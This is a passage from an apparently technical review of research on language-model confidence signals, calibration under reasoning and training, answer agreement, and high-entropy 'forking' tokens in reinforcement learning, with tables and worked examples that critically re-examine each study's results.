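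The most obvious difference is that Xu and colleagues studied a method called Soft Thinking rather than ordinary chains of thought. At each position, the model continues from a blend of the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. When the model is unsure, the blend can carry forward several incompatible continuations, whereas an ordinary trace keeps only one. Xu and colleagues suspect that this adds noise, which builds up until the model becomes confident in something it has little support for. If they are right, the reversal is a result of Soft Thinking and is weak evidence about written traces.

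Repetition could also contribute, because it raises token confidence and wrong traces were generally longer in the experiments. Counting low-confidence positions in ordinary traces from the same models on the same questions would show how much of the reversal depends on Soft Thinking.

### Learning from the whole curve

Researchers can train a program to find whatever in the confidence curve predicts correctness, instead of choosing a feature such as the slope or the number of rises themselves. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* does this with NeuralConf, a small neural network whose only input is the confidence at each token, up to the last 2,048 tokens. The confidence values came from a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which generated 128 traces per question for 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH and the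 science and mathematics parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. For each benchmark, the researchers trained the network on 600 questions with known answers and tested it on 300 others.

NeuralConf separated correct from incorrect traces better than the average confidence over the same final stretch did, at every length tested. This is the best evidence that the course of confidence contains information that its average does not. Most of the information about correctness was near the end of the trace. Windows of 64 tokens predicted correctness better the closer they were to the final answer, and the last part of a trace was generally more informative than an equally long part at the beginning.

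The advantage nearly vanished when NeuralConf's scores served as weights in a vote:

| Method, 128 traces per question | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Vote among the 90% most confident near the end | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| Vote weighted by NeuralConf | 94.1 | 94.9 | 82.4 |

With 300 test questions per benchmark, the gains over majority voting amount to about two questions, one question and two questions.

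NeuralConf works on new questions from the benchmark it was trained on, but the study reports no test of training it on one benchmark and applying it to another, so how well it transfers is mostly unknown. The pattern it relies on is also weaker in some subjects. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions about logical arguments, NeuralConf did only modestly better than chance with traces from the 1.5B model, and considerably better with traces from a 7B model. Unlike a plain average, NeuralConf needs an answer key for its training questions, so a reward based on it would still depend on human-supplied answers.

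## Does reasoning make a model more confident in wrong answers?

Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with and without a long reasoning phase, which a setting in their prompt template turns on or off. Everything else, including the weights and the eight attempts per problem, stayed the same. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show on its own whether reasoning makes a model more confident in wrong answers, because the two usually also differ in training data, size and much else.

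The model still writes out a solution when its reasoning phase is off. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B averaged about 1,200 tokens with the phase off and 5,250 with it on, so for mathematics, at least, the experiment compares a short chain of thought with a long one.

### How often wrong answers coincide

Disagreement between attempts can expose an error only if the wrong answers differ from one another. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the attempts at one problem are the same. If n attempts are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

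C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the different wrong answers

Suppose six of the eight attempts are wrong and their answers are 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 20. The numerator is 3·2 + 2·1 + 1·0 = 8 and the denominator is 6·5 = 30, so C is 8/30, or 0.27. If five of the six had been 12, C would be 20/30, or 0.67. Althoubi averages the index over all problems with at least two wrong attempts.

The table gives this average for each mode, along with the share of problems that the model got mostly wrong (three or fewer of eight attempts right).

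| Problems | Model | Collision, off | Collision, on | Mostly wrong, off | Mostly wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC (contest mathematics) | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
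| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The collision index rises in all ten comparisons. If the mode made no difference, the chance of all ten rising would be 1 in 1,024. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the ten comparisons involve only two models on the same problems, and four of the ten 95% intervals include zero. Althoubi relies on the consistent direction rather than on any single comparison.

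GPQA questions have only three wrong options, so two wrong answers would match a third of the time even if errors were spread evenly. This partly explains the high values on the multiple-choice sets. It cannot explain the rise, because the options are the same in both modes. A fixed preference for, say, the first option in the list cannot explain the rise either.

A more serious concern is that the two modes fail on different problems. Qwen3-8B had at least two wrong attempts on 117 MATH-500 problems with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on, and those 25 may be problems with one especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had at least two wrong attempts. On the 21 such problems for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the index still rose with reasoning on, from 0.374 to 0.457. It rose in all nine comparisons with enough shared problems,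 by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 when problems were not matched. The intervals for only three of these nine increases exclude zero, all on multiple-choice sets, so the evidence on mathematics is weaker.

Althoubi also counts distinct answers. Qwen3-8B gave 339 different answers on MATH-500 with reasoning on and 522 with it off. This count is less informative than the index because the model made about 170 errors in 4,000 attempts with reasoning on and about 620 with it off. Fewer errors would produce fewer distinct answers even if the errors were just as scattered.

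The pattern extends to other models on MATH-500. The four reasoning models in the study, including two from the Olmo family, had collision indices between 0.480 and 0.707. The four models without reasoning, including two Gemma models, had indices between 0.297 and 0.441. Althoubi had predicted that 0.45 would separate the two groups. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the groups overlapped slightly.

### Fewer problems that go mostly wrong

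Reasoning also makes the model right more often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems the model got mostly wrong fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The fall was largest on contest mathematics and smallest on GPQA, where Qwen3-8B still got about a third of the questions mostly wrong.

These two effects nearly cancel out in how much voting helps. On MATH-500, voting among eight attempts raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and by 3.5 points for the other four. The reasoning models had less room to improve because they were already right about 96% of the time. Voting gave both groups a quarter of the improvement still possible, so the reasoning models' smaller gain doesn't show that concentrated errors made voting less useful. Althoubi withdrew the threefold difference as a finding.

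Voting may work less well for reasoning models on problems where at least one attempt was right but most were wrong. On these problems, it picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The reasoning models had too few such problems for the difference to be statistically clear (p = 0.10).

With reasoning on, agreement also became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks combined. The 32B model showed the same pattern. However, these figures pool different problems, and AUROC fell on only three of the five benchmarks taken separately.

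With reasoning, then, fewer problems have a wrong majority answer, but on those that do, wrong attempts are more likely to match and so earn a reward based on agreement.

### Why the answer becomes easy to predict

Reasoning can change how the probability a model assigns to its own answer relates to correctness. Althoubi fitted a score to six confidence signals on MATH-500. In that score, the log-probability of Qwen3-8B's answer tokens had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. According to Althoubi, answer log-probability predicts correctness in the first mode and error in the second, even though the model's parameters are the same. For the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes (−0.080 off, −0.379 on), so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the 8B model.

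A negative weight on log-probability means that a high log-probability counts against an answer once the other five signals, including agreement, are taken into account. It doesn't show that confident answers are more often wrong overall. On MATH-500, low entropy at the answer tokens, a closely related signal, weakly predicted correctness when used alone, with an AUROC between 0.586 and 0.618 for both Qwen3 models in both modes. The study gives no intervals for the weights, and the weight for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on depends on the few problems the model still got wrong.

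Althoubi's proposed cause is still plausible. The reasoning has usually reached an answer before the answer tokens appear, so their probability is weak evidence of whether the answer is correct. The same applies to Bahuguna's near-certain answer letters on GPQA.

*The Cost of Reasoning* tests this explanation in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers call the process implicit answer conditioning. They used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well each confidence signal ranks answers. The ratio is 1 if discarding answers from least to most confident removes every error before any correct answer, and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images.

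| How the model answers | % right | Answer probability | Self-rating | Agreement of ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 63.6 | 0.432 | 0.473 | 0.345 |
| After a chain-of-thought prompt | 70.4 | 0.219 | 0.557 | 0.684 |
| Version trained to reason | 80.3 | 0.011 | 0.291 | 0.767 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the probability of the answer whether the answer was right or wrong, which fits the similar rise over the course of right and wrong traces. As accuracy rises, the answer's probability becomes less informative about whether the answer is correct, and in the trained version it is almost useless for this purpose.

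Length alone doesn't explain the increase, since confidence was lower on longer traces. To test whether stating the answer in the trace contributes, the researchers took 3,900 questions about everyday images on which the trace mentioned the final answer. They masked every mention and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 of direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On these questions, most of the drop in the rejection ratio relative to direct answers came from the answer appearing in the model's own text.

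Masking helped much less on MathVista, where it raised the ratio from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 for direct answers to the same questions. The steps of a mathematical derivation can determine its result, so the answer can still be easy to predict after the result is masked. Masking may also remove numbers that the derivation needs. Random masking lowered the ratio to −0.032, which suggests that it disrupted the reasoning.

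The most extreme case came from a small extra experiment in which the researchers had the model reason and answer several times in one conversation, with its earlier answers still in the context. After the first round, the log-probability of its answer rose almost to zero, which is a probability of nearly 100%.

Reasoning made agreement between answers a better guide to correctness here, but a slightly worse one in Althoubi's experiment. This may be because the models behaved differently without reasoning. The vision-language model answered in one or two tokens, so its ten answers were just draws from one narrow set of probabilities, whereas Qwen3 still wrote a full solution with its reasoning phase off. Some reasoning may make agreement more informative while much more reasoning adds nothing, although the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures.

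In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) also found that confidence barely predicted correctness. They asked reasoning models factual multiple-choice questions and then disputed the correct answers. The models' confidence averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and its AUROC for correctness was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Li et al. suggest that writing a long justification makes a model highly confident.

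The way they computed confidence explains much of the narrow range. They averaged log-probabilities over the phrase "The correct answer: X", in which only X carries information. If the four fixed tokens have a probability of nearly 1 and the option letter has a probability of 0.7, the score is

exp[(log 1 + log 1 + log 1 + log 1 + log 0.7) / 5] = 0.93

So a score of 93% can hide considerable doubt about the letter. Averaging would not change the ranking if the model were always certain of the fixed tokens, so averaging alone doesn't explain the low AUROC. But small variations in the wording could outweigh the letter's effect on the score. Li and colleagues also didn't run the same models without reasoning, so their explanation is untested.

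### When longer reasoning improves stated confidence

A model's stated confidence can differ from the probability of the answer tokens because it can also reflect what happened in the reasoning trace, such as a second answer the model considered and rejected.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that a model's stated confidence becomes much more informative with reasoning. They gave 270 factual recall and mathematics questions to a 32B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and controlled how long it reasoned. If the model stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. If it reached the limit, they cut the reasoning off. The model then gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

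| Questions | % right, no reasoning | AUROC, no reasoning | % right, 200 tokens | AUROC, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.56 | 55 | 0.72 |
| Factual recall | 51 | 0.66 | 53 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | 27 | 0.59 | 56 | 0.73 |

The overall AUROC reached 0.80 within a budget of 500 tokens. Average confidence stayed around 95% for right answers and fell to around 80% for wrong ones. In this experiment, reasoning made the model less confident in its errors, although 80% is still far too high for answers that are all wrong.

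The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right, so the improvement there must come from better confidence estimates. On mathematics, some of the improvement could come from the mixture of grade-school and contest problems, since a model that has started on a problem can probably tell which kind it is. The baseline is also unusually weak, because this model learned to reason before answering and forcing it to answer immediately takes it outside its training.

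Podolak and Verma argue that a model has no reliable sense of its own uncertainty until it explores possible answers. As evidence, they showed that a second model, given only the trace, could reconstruct similar confidence levels. This shows that the trace contains the information, but not that the first model lacked it before reasoning. Yeom and colleagues used a probe that predicted, before a model had written anything, how spread out its answers would be. The information may therefore exist in the model's internal states even if the model can't state it.

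This account also fits with answer probability becoming a less useful measure of confidence. In Podolak and Verma's illustration, a model asked where Charles Babbage was born considers London, returns to Cambridge, and then answers "Cambridge" with 80% confidence. After that reasoning, the token "Cambridge" has a probability close to 1, but the stated 80% can still reflect the doubt about London.

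Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) conclude in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that longer reasoning can make stated confidence less trustworthy. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, using four prompts ranging from a request for an immediate answer to a request for a thorough check of several approaches. They report that calibration error was worst with brief reasoning.

The study's own results don't support the idea that more reasoning increases overconfidence. From no reasoning to the most thorough prompt, accuracy rose from 46% to 74% and average confidence rose from about 95% to 98%, so the gap between them roughly halved, from 49 points to 25. The reported calibration errors, between 0.015 and 0.104, cannot be right, because expected calibration error is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was at least 0.24 with every prompt. Only 42% of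 responses had a readable answer and confidence, and uncertain responses may have been the most likely to be excluded.

Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a reasoning model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate. The concentration of answers that comes with reasoning therefore does not always increase as the model reasons for longer.

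### The act of reasoning and the training behind it

Experiments that switch a model's reasoning mode or change its prompt isolate the effect of writing a longer trace. They don't show how much of the overconfidence comes from training, because the model's weights already reflect whatever the developers rewarded.

*Know When You're Wrong* compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with GRPO, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The seven tasks included classification, trivia and grade-school mathematics. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen class or, for open answers, as a self-rating like P(True).

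| Version of Qwen3-4B | % right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the paper's summary, GRPO made confidence less reliable, but the table shows that it left discrimination almost unchanged and slightly lowered the calibration error, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. GRPO did poorly only in comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that more of it doesn't repair calibration, but not how much damage the first round did.

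The proposed mechanism depends on what each method rewards. Suppose A is the right label for 60% of questions of a certain kind and B for the other 40%, and the model cannot tell which are which. Let p be the probability it gives to A.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss, −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p) (lower is better) | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| Expected reward, 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) (higher is better) | 0.52 | 0.60 |

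Suppose answer A is right in 60% of cases and answer B in the other 40%. Supervised fine-tuning heavily penalizes a model that gives A a probability near 1 whenever B is right, whereas a reward for correctness is highest on average if the model always answers A. Over many GRPO updates, even a slightly higher average reward can push an answer's probability close to 1.

The starting model's confidence scores fit this account because most were close to 0 or 1. In a test that used the scores to decide which trivia questions needed a document search, only about 6% of questions had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with about 82% after supervised fine-tuning.

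However, the training data also contained questions asking whether an answer was correct, so supervised fine-tuning taught the model directly to judge its own answers. The gain from fine-tuning may not carry over to confidence in the reasoning itself. Most of the tasks also require little reasoning.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, reports the same contrast in Qwen3 models of three sizes trained on commonsense questions and content moderation. For the 8B model on commonsense questions, calibration error was 16.8% before training, 6.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 14.8% after GRPO. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.3% with supervised fine-tuning and to 83.8% with GRPO. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, as the paper's plots for the smallest model suggest, its average confidence equals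 its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that estimate, confidence barely changed, from about 97% before GRPO to 99% after.

They attribute this more to the reasoning than to the reward. They sampled 64 responses per question from the models before training and measured the probability of the final decision token. Depending on the model and task, that probability exceeded 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses. Since GRPO can only make some of a model's existing responses more likely than others, it had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce.

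In Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison, the models trained with GRPO reasoned before answering, while the supervised ones answered directly. The supervised models may therefore be better calibrated partly because they have no reasoning trace that reveals the answer. These results fit the masking experiment, since in both cases the answer token mostly repeats a decision the model has already written down.

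The vision-language results don't separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning length either. Answer probability was least informative in the version trained to reason. That could be an effect of its training, but it also wrote about eight times as many reasoning tokens on MathVista as the prompted version (1,373 versus 168).

Researchers also disagree about how correctness-based training affects confidence in general. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* states that rewarding the final outcome often causes overconfidence. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues report in *Thinking Out Loud* that both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on reasoning traces can improve the calibration of stated confidence. Part of the disagreement may come from how confidence is measured, since a model can learn to express doubt in words while the probabilities of its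 answer tokens stay close to 1.

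## What do the few high-entropy tokens decide?

A model is almost certain of most of the tokens it writes. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B as it reasoned through AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% were above 0.672 nats. They call this top 20% forking tokens because they believe the reasoning can branch there and the token drawn sets its direction.

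The high-entropy tokens account for most of a trace's average entropy. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to the total. A reward for low average entropy therefore acts mainly on the high-entropy tokens, since the rest have almost no entropy to lose. The possible harm depends on what the model is choosing between at those tokens.

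### The words at uncertain positions

Wang and colleagues computed the average entropy of every token that appeared more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the highest averages include connectives such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose" and "define". The 100 with the lowest are mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) shows the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

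Counting individual high-entropy positions gives a different result from averaging entropy by word. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy are mostly mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "times" and formatting such as line breaks. "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" appear instead among the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Connectives can still lead a ranking by average entropy while mathematical terms and line breaks fill most of the high-entropy positions, because such a ranking gives a rare word the same weight as a common one. *Mitigating Overthinking* also reports mainly transition words, but its chart includes only complete English words, not symbols or line breaks.

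Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, looked for tokens involved in planning. They collected phrases of three to five words that recur across many successful solutions, such as "let's consider the case", and counted every token in these phrases as a planning token. Most planning tokens were among the top 30% of tokens by entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The researchers suggest that many of the other high-entropy tokens vary the phrasing or the calculation without changing the overall approach.

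The 10% figure probably understates how many of these tokens matter. A list of common phrases misses decisions specific to one problem, such as which formula to apply. The figure also can't be large if planning phrases are rare. If 3% of all tokens were planning tokens and every one of them had high entropy, they would make up only 10% of the top 30% by entropy.

Training also affects which words a model is uncertain about. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained models to judge whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. After reinforcement learning alone, the forking tokens tended to be general connectives such as "but" and "because". The forking tokens were more specific to the task when a model had first learned from worked examples.

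### An uncertain decision and an uncertain wording

Suppose a model has to count the three-person committees, drawn from four women and five men, that include at least one woman. It writes:

"First, count all the committees: 84. Of these, 10 have only men. So the answer is 74."

If the model had written "choose" after "First,", it might have multiplied the 4 ways to choose one woman by the 28 ways to choose two of the other eight people, for a total of 112. That method is wrong because it counts a committee with two women twice. The model could also have written "Therefore" or "Thus" instead of "So", but the answer would still have been 74.

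Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, define a quantity that separates these cases. Let Q(v) be the chance of ending with a right answer if the next token is v. The forking value ν is the variance of Q over the model's possible next tokens, and it splits into two factors:

ν = C · κ, where C = 1 − Σ p(v)², summed over all tokens v

C is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ. The other factor, κ, is half the average squared difference in Q between two draws that differ, so it measures how much changing the token affects Q. If "count" leads to a right answer 90% of the time and "choose" 10% of the time, the two positions compare as follows.

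| | After "First," | Before "the answer is 74" |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | count 0.6, choose 0.4 | So 0.4, Therefore 0.3, Thus 0.3 |
| Token entropy | 0.67 nats | 1.09 nats |
| C (two draws differ) | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| κ (effect of a change) | 0.32 | 0 |
| Forking value | 0.154 | 0 |

The harmless choice of wording has higher entropy than the choice of method, which barely exceeds the 0.672 cutoff for a forking token. If the model gave "count" a probability of 0.7 and the alternative 0.3, the entropy would be 0.61, below the cutoff.

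Entropy can also be high when one token is much more likely than any other, as *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. If one token has a probability of 0.8 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.2 equally, the entropy is 1.88 nats, nearly three times that of an even choice between two tokens. The paper proposes using the gap between the two highest probabilities instead, which is about 0.8 in this case and zero for an even choice. Neither measure shows whether the choice is one of method or of wording. Finding out requires continuing the text from each alternative and comparing the answers.

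### Changing the temperature at some positions

Wang and colleagues also tested their forking tokens by changing how randomly the model draws them. A sampling program divides the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. The team used one temperature at positions with an entropy above 0.672 and another at all other positions. They kept one of the two at 1 and varied the other.

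On AIME 2024 and 2025, lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising the temperature did far less harm at these positions than at the others, where it could make the model produce nonsense. The researchers conclude that the tokens at high-entropy positions, called forking tokens, benefit from high entropy.

However, the same temperature change has very different effects at the two kinds of position. The table shows the effect on a choice between two tokens.

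| Probability of the likelier token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy position | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Low-entropy position | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.969 |

Lowering the temperature at low-entropy positions leaves the text almost unchanged, so it could hardly have reduced accuracy. Raising it there increases the chance of an unlikely token from 0.1% to 3.1%, or about 25 in every 800 tokens. Most low-entropy tokens are easy to predict but still necessary, and a wrong digit or word ending can ruin a solution.

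Accuracy drops when the high-entropy positions are made more deterministic, which is better evidence. If the model chose only between synonyms there, always taking the most likely one should have little effect on accuracy. But the experiment changes about a fifth of all positions at once, so it cannot show how many of them matter. Some of the drop could also come from repetition, which low temperatures tend to cause in long texts.

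### Training on a fifth of the tokens

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models using reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally gives every token in a trace the same training signal, but they kept the signal only for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and set it to zero for the rest. They also trained the models with ordinary DAPO and tested both versions on six sets of mathematics problems, with sixteen attempts per problem.

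| Model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | Gain | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 | Average gain on other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | 4.10 | 7.71 | 11.04 | 1.46 |
| 14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | 2.99 | 5.21 | 4.79 | 1.98 |
| 8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | 0.53 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The 8B model did much worse when trained on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy than when trained on all tokens. Compared with training on the highest-entropy 20%, the larger models lost a little accuracy when trained on the top 10% and more when trained on all tokens. Although the 32B model was trained only on mathematics, it also did better on programming problems when it learned from the top 10% or 20% of tokens instead of all of them.

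Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that high-entropy tokens drive nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. But training on these tokens can be enough to improve a model even if they aren't the ones that decide the reasoning. In this kind of training, the gradient on a sampled token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.4 for a token with a probability of 0.6 and 0.001 for one with a probability of 0.999. The half of the tokens with almost no entropy would therefore contribute little to training even if the answer depended on them. The model also uses the same parameters at every position, so it can get better at arithmetic without any direct training signal on the digits.

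Longer reasoning may explain part of the gain, since the models trained on the top 20% of tokens wrote longer responses, by an average of 1,378 tokens at 32B and 2,876 at 14B. Three quarters of the 32B model's average gain comes from the two AIME sets, which have only 60 problems in total.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 8B model and got mixed results. They trained one version with the original script, adapted to their own data and schedule. They also applied the 20% rule with their own DAPO settings, choosing the tokens either from the whole batch or within each response. The table shows accuracy averaged over three late checkpoints of a single run.

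| Tokens that update the 8B model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20%, original script | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Top 20% of the batch, same settings as "All" | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20% of each response, same settings as "All" | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

With otherwise identical settings, applying the rule across the whole batch lowered accuracy on all three sets, while applying it within each response raised accuracy on both AIME sets. Zhao and colleagues explain that a batch-wide ranking favors long, uncertain responses, most of which are wrong. Short, correct responses can lose nearly all their tokens. The original experiment therefore changed which responses the model learned from as well as which tokens.

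Differences of a few points in single runs are also unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues ran ordinary DAPO with the training problems in three different orders, the standard deviation was 10.7 points on MATH-500, 5.0 on AIME 2024 and 3.2 on AIME 2025. The original gain of 0.53 points at 8B is far smaller than any of these. The 32B gains are larger, but without repeated runs at that size, it is hard to tell how much of them is chance.

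Entropy seems to identify useful tokens better than chance. Zhao and colleagues' method weights tokens by their entropy rank within the response, with the weight falling smoothly from the highest-entropy token to the lowest. Assigning the ranks at random lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on MATH-500, 8.3 on AIME 2024 and 6.0 on AIME 2025. Reversing the ranks, so that the most confident tokens received the most weight, lowered it by 16 to 18 points.

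Nearly all the evidence comes from the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated itself, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Further training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy then worked better than training on all tokens, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that the researchers call the result less convincing than those for Qwen3.

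### Resampling from individual tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested individual tokens directly. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question. At each token position in its response, they inserted every alternative the model had given a probability of at least 5%, up to ten per position, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. This took about a million tokens per response, so they tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

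In one trace, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common one across continuations until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. On a physics question, the model had derived an expression that equals 8.9, but at the decisive token, the first digit, it gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. It wrote 9.8, the familiar value for gravity on Earth.

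Some real forks look like choices of wording. In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model continued with an opening parenthesis or the word "by". One cannot reliably identify forks by looking at the words, which is a problem for both word clouds and lists of planning phrases.

Bigelow and colleagues tested for abrupt changes in the distribution of answers and found at least one in 27% of the GSM8K traces and 43% of the MMLU traces, but none in a simple coin-flip task. They also estimated how often a sampled text would avoid every alternative token that shifts the answers substantially, which means by about 42 percentage points when there are two possible answers. The average chance was only 18% on GSM8K and 13% on MMLU. Forks therefore seem common, at least in this older model's short solutions, but the study did not sort them by entropy.

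In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) cut one solution to each MATH-500 problem at ten positions, chosen by how much entropy rose from the previous token. Five came from the tenth of positions with the largest rises and five from the tenth with the smallest. They then regenerated the rest of the solution sixteen times from each cut. The sixteen attempts gave on average about ten different answers (63% of the number of attempts) after large rises and seven and a half (47%) after small ones.

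The difference suggests that rises in entropy help locate forks. But each rewrite also resamples every later token, which is presumably why the answers varied so much even after the smallest rises. If large rises tend to come earlier in a solution, they would also leave more text to resample. Zhou and colleagues also used a sampling method that repeatedly rewrites the end of a solution and tends to keep versions with high overall probability. Choosing where to start each rewrite by rises in entropy, instead of at random, improved accuracy on MATH-500 for all five models they tried, by 0.1 to 5.9 points.

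Zhao and colleagues tested this most directly by measuring forking values. They took 400 right and 400 wrong responses by Qwen3-8B-Base to problems that it sometimes solved. They inserted several possible next tokens at positions throughout each response and sampled 48 continuations from each token, 3.58 million in total. Averaging the results by entropy rank and weighting each group by its size gives the following shares of the total forking value.

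| Entropy rank within the response | Share in right responses | Share in wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.25% to 2.5% | 18% | 22% |
| 2.5% to 20% | 38% | 52% |
| 20% to 40% | 33% | 18% |
| Remaining 60% | 4% | 0% |

The top 20% of tokens by entropy account for 62% of the forking value in right responses and 82% in wrong ones. This supports the claim that most decisions occur at high-entropy tokens, but less strongly than the training results might suggest. In right responses, about a third of the forking value lies just below the 20% cutoff, although the estimate for that group is very uncertain.

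High-entropy positions hold most of the forking value mainly because the next token varies more there. The effect of a change, κ, was roughly the same across most of the ranking. It was clearly higher only near the top, at about six times the usual level for the top 0.25% of tokens (about two per response).

Even these tokens usually have little effect on their own. The average forking value in the top 0.25% was 0.0082 in right responses. Its square root is 0.09, so the choice of token typically changed the chance of a right answer by about nine percentage points. For tokens between 2.5% and 20%, the same calculation gives about three points in right responses and one in wrong ones. A few tokens can still be decisive when the average is low, as in the committee example, but these averages are evidence against the idea that every forking token sets the direction of the reasoning.

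Some decisions may also take more than one token. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled whole sentences in traces from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It found that sentences that organize the reasoning had more effect on what followed than sentences that carry out calculations. Sentences that begin with different words can propose the same plan, so tests that replace one token at a time may miss such decisions.

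### Where reinforcement learning changes a model's choices

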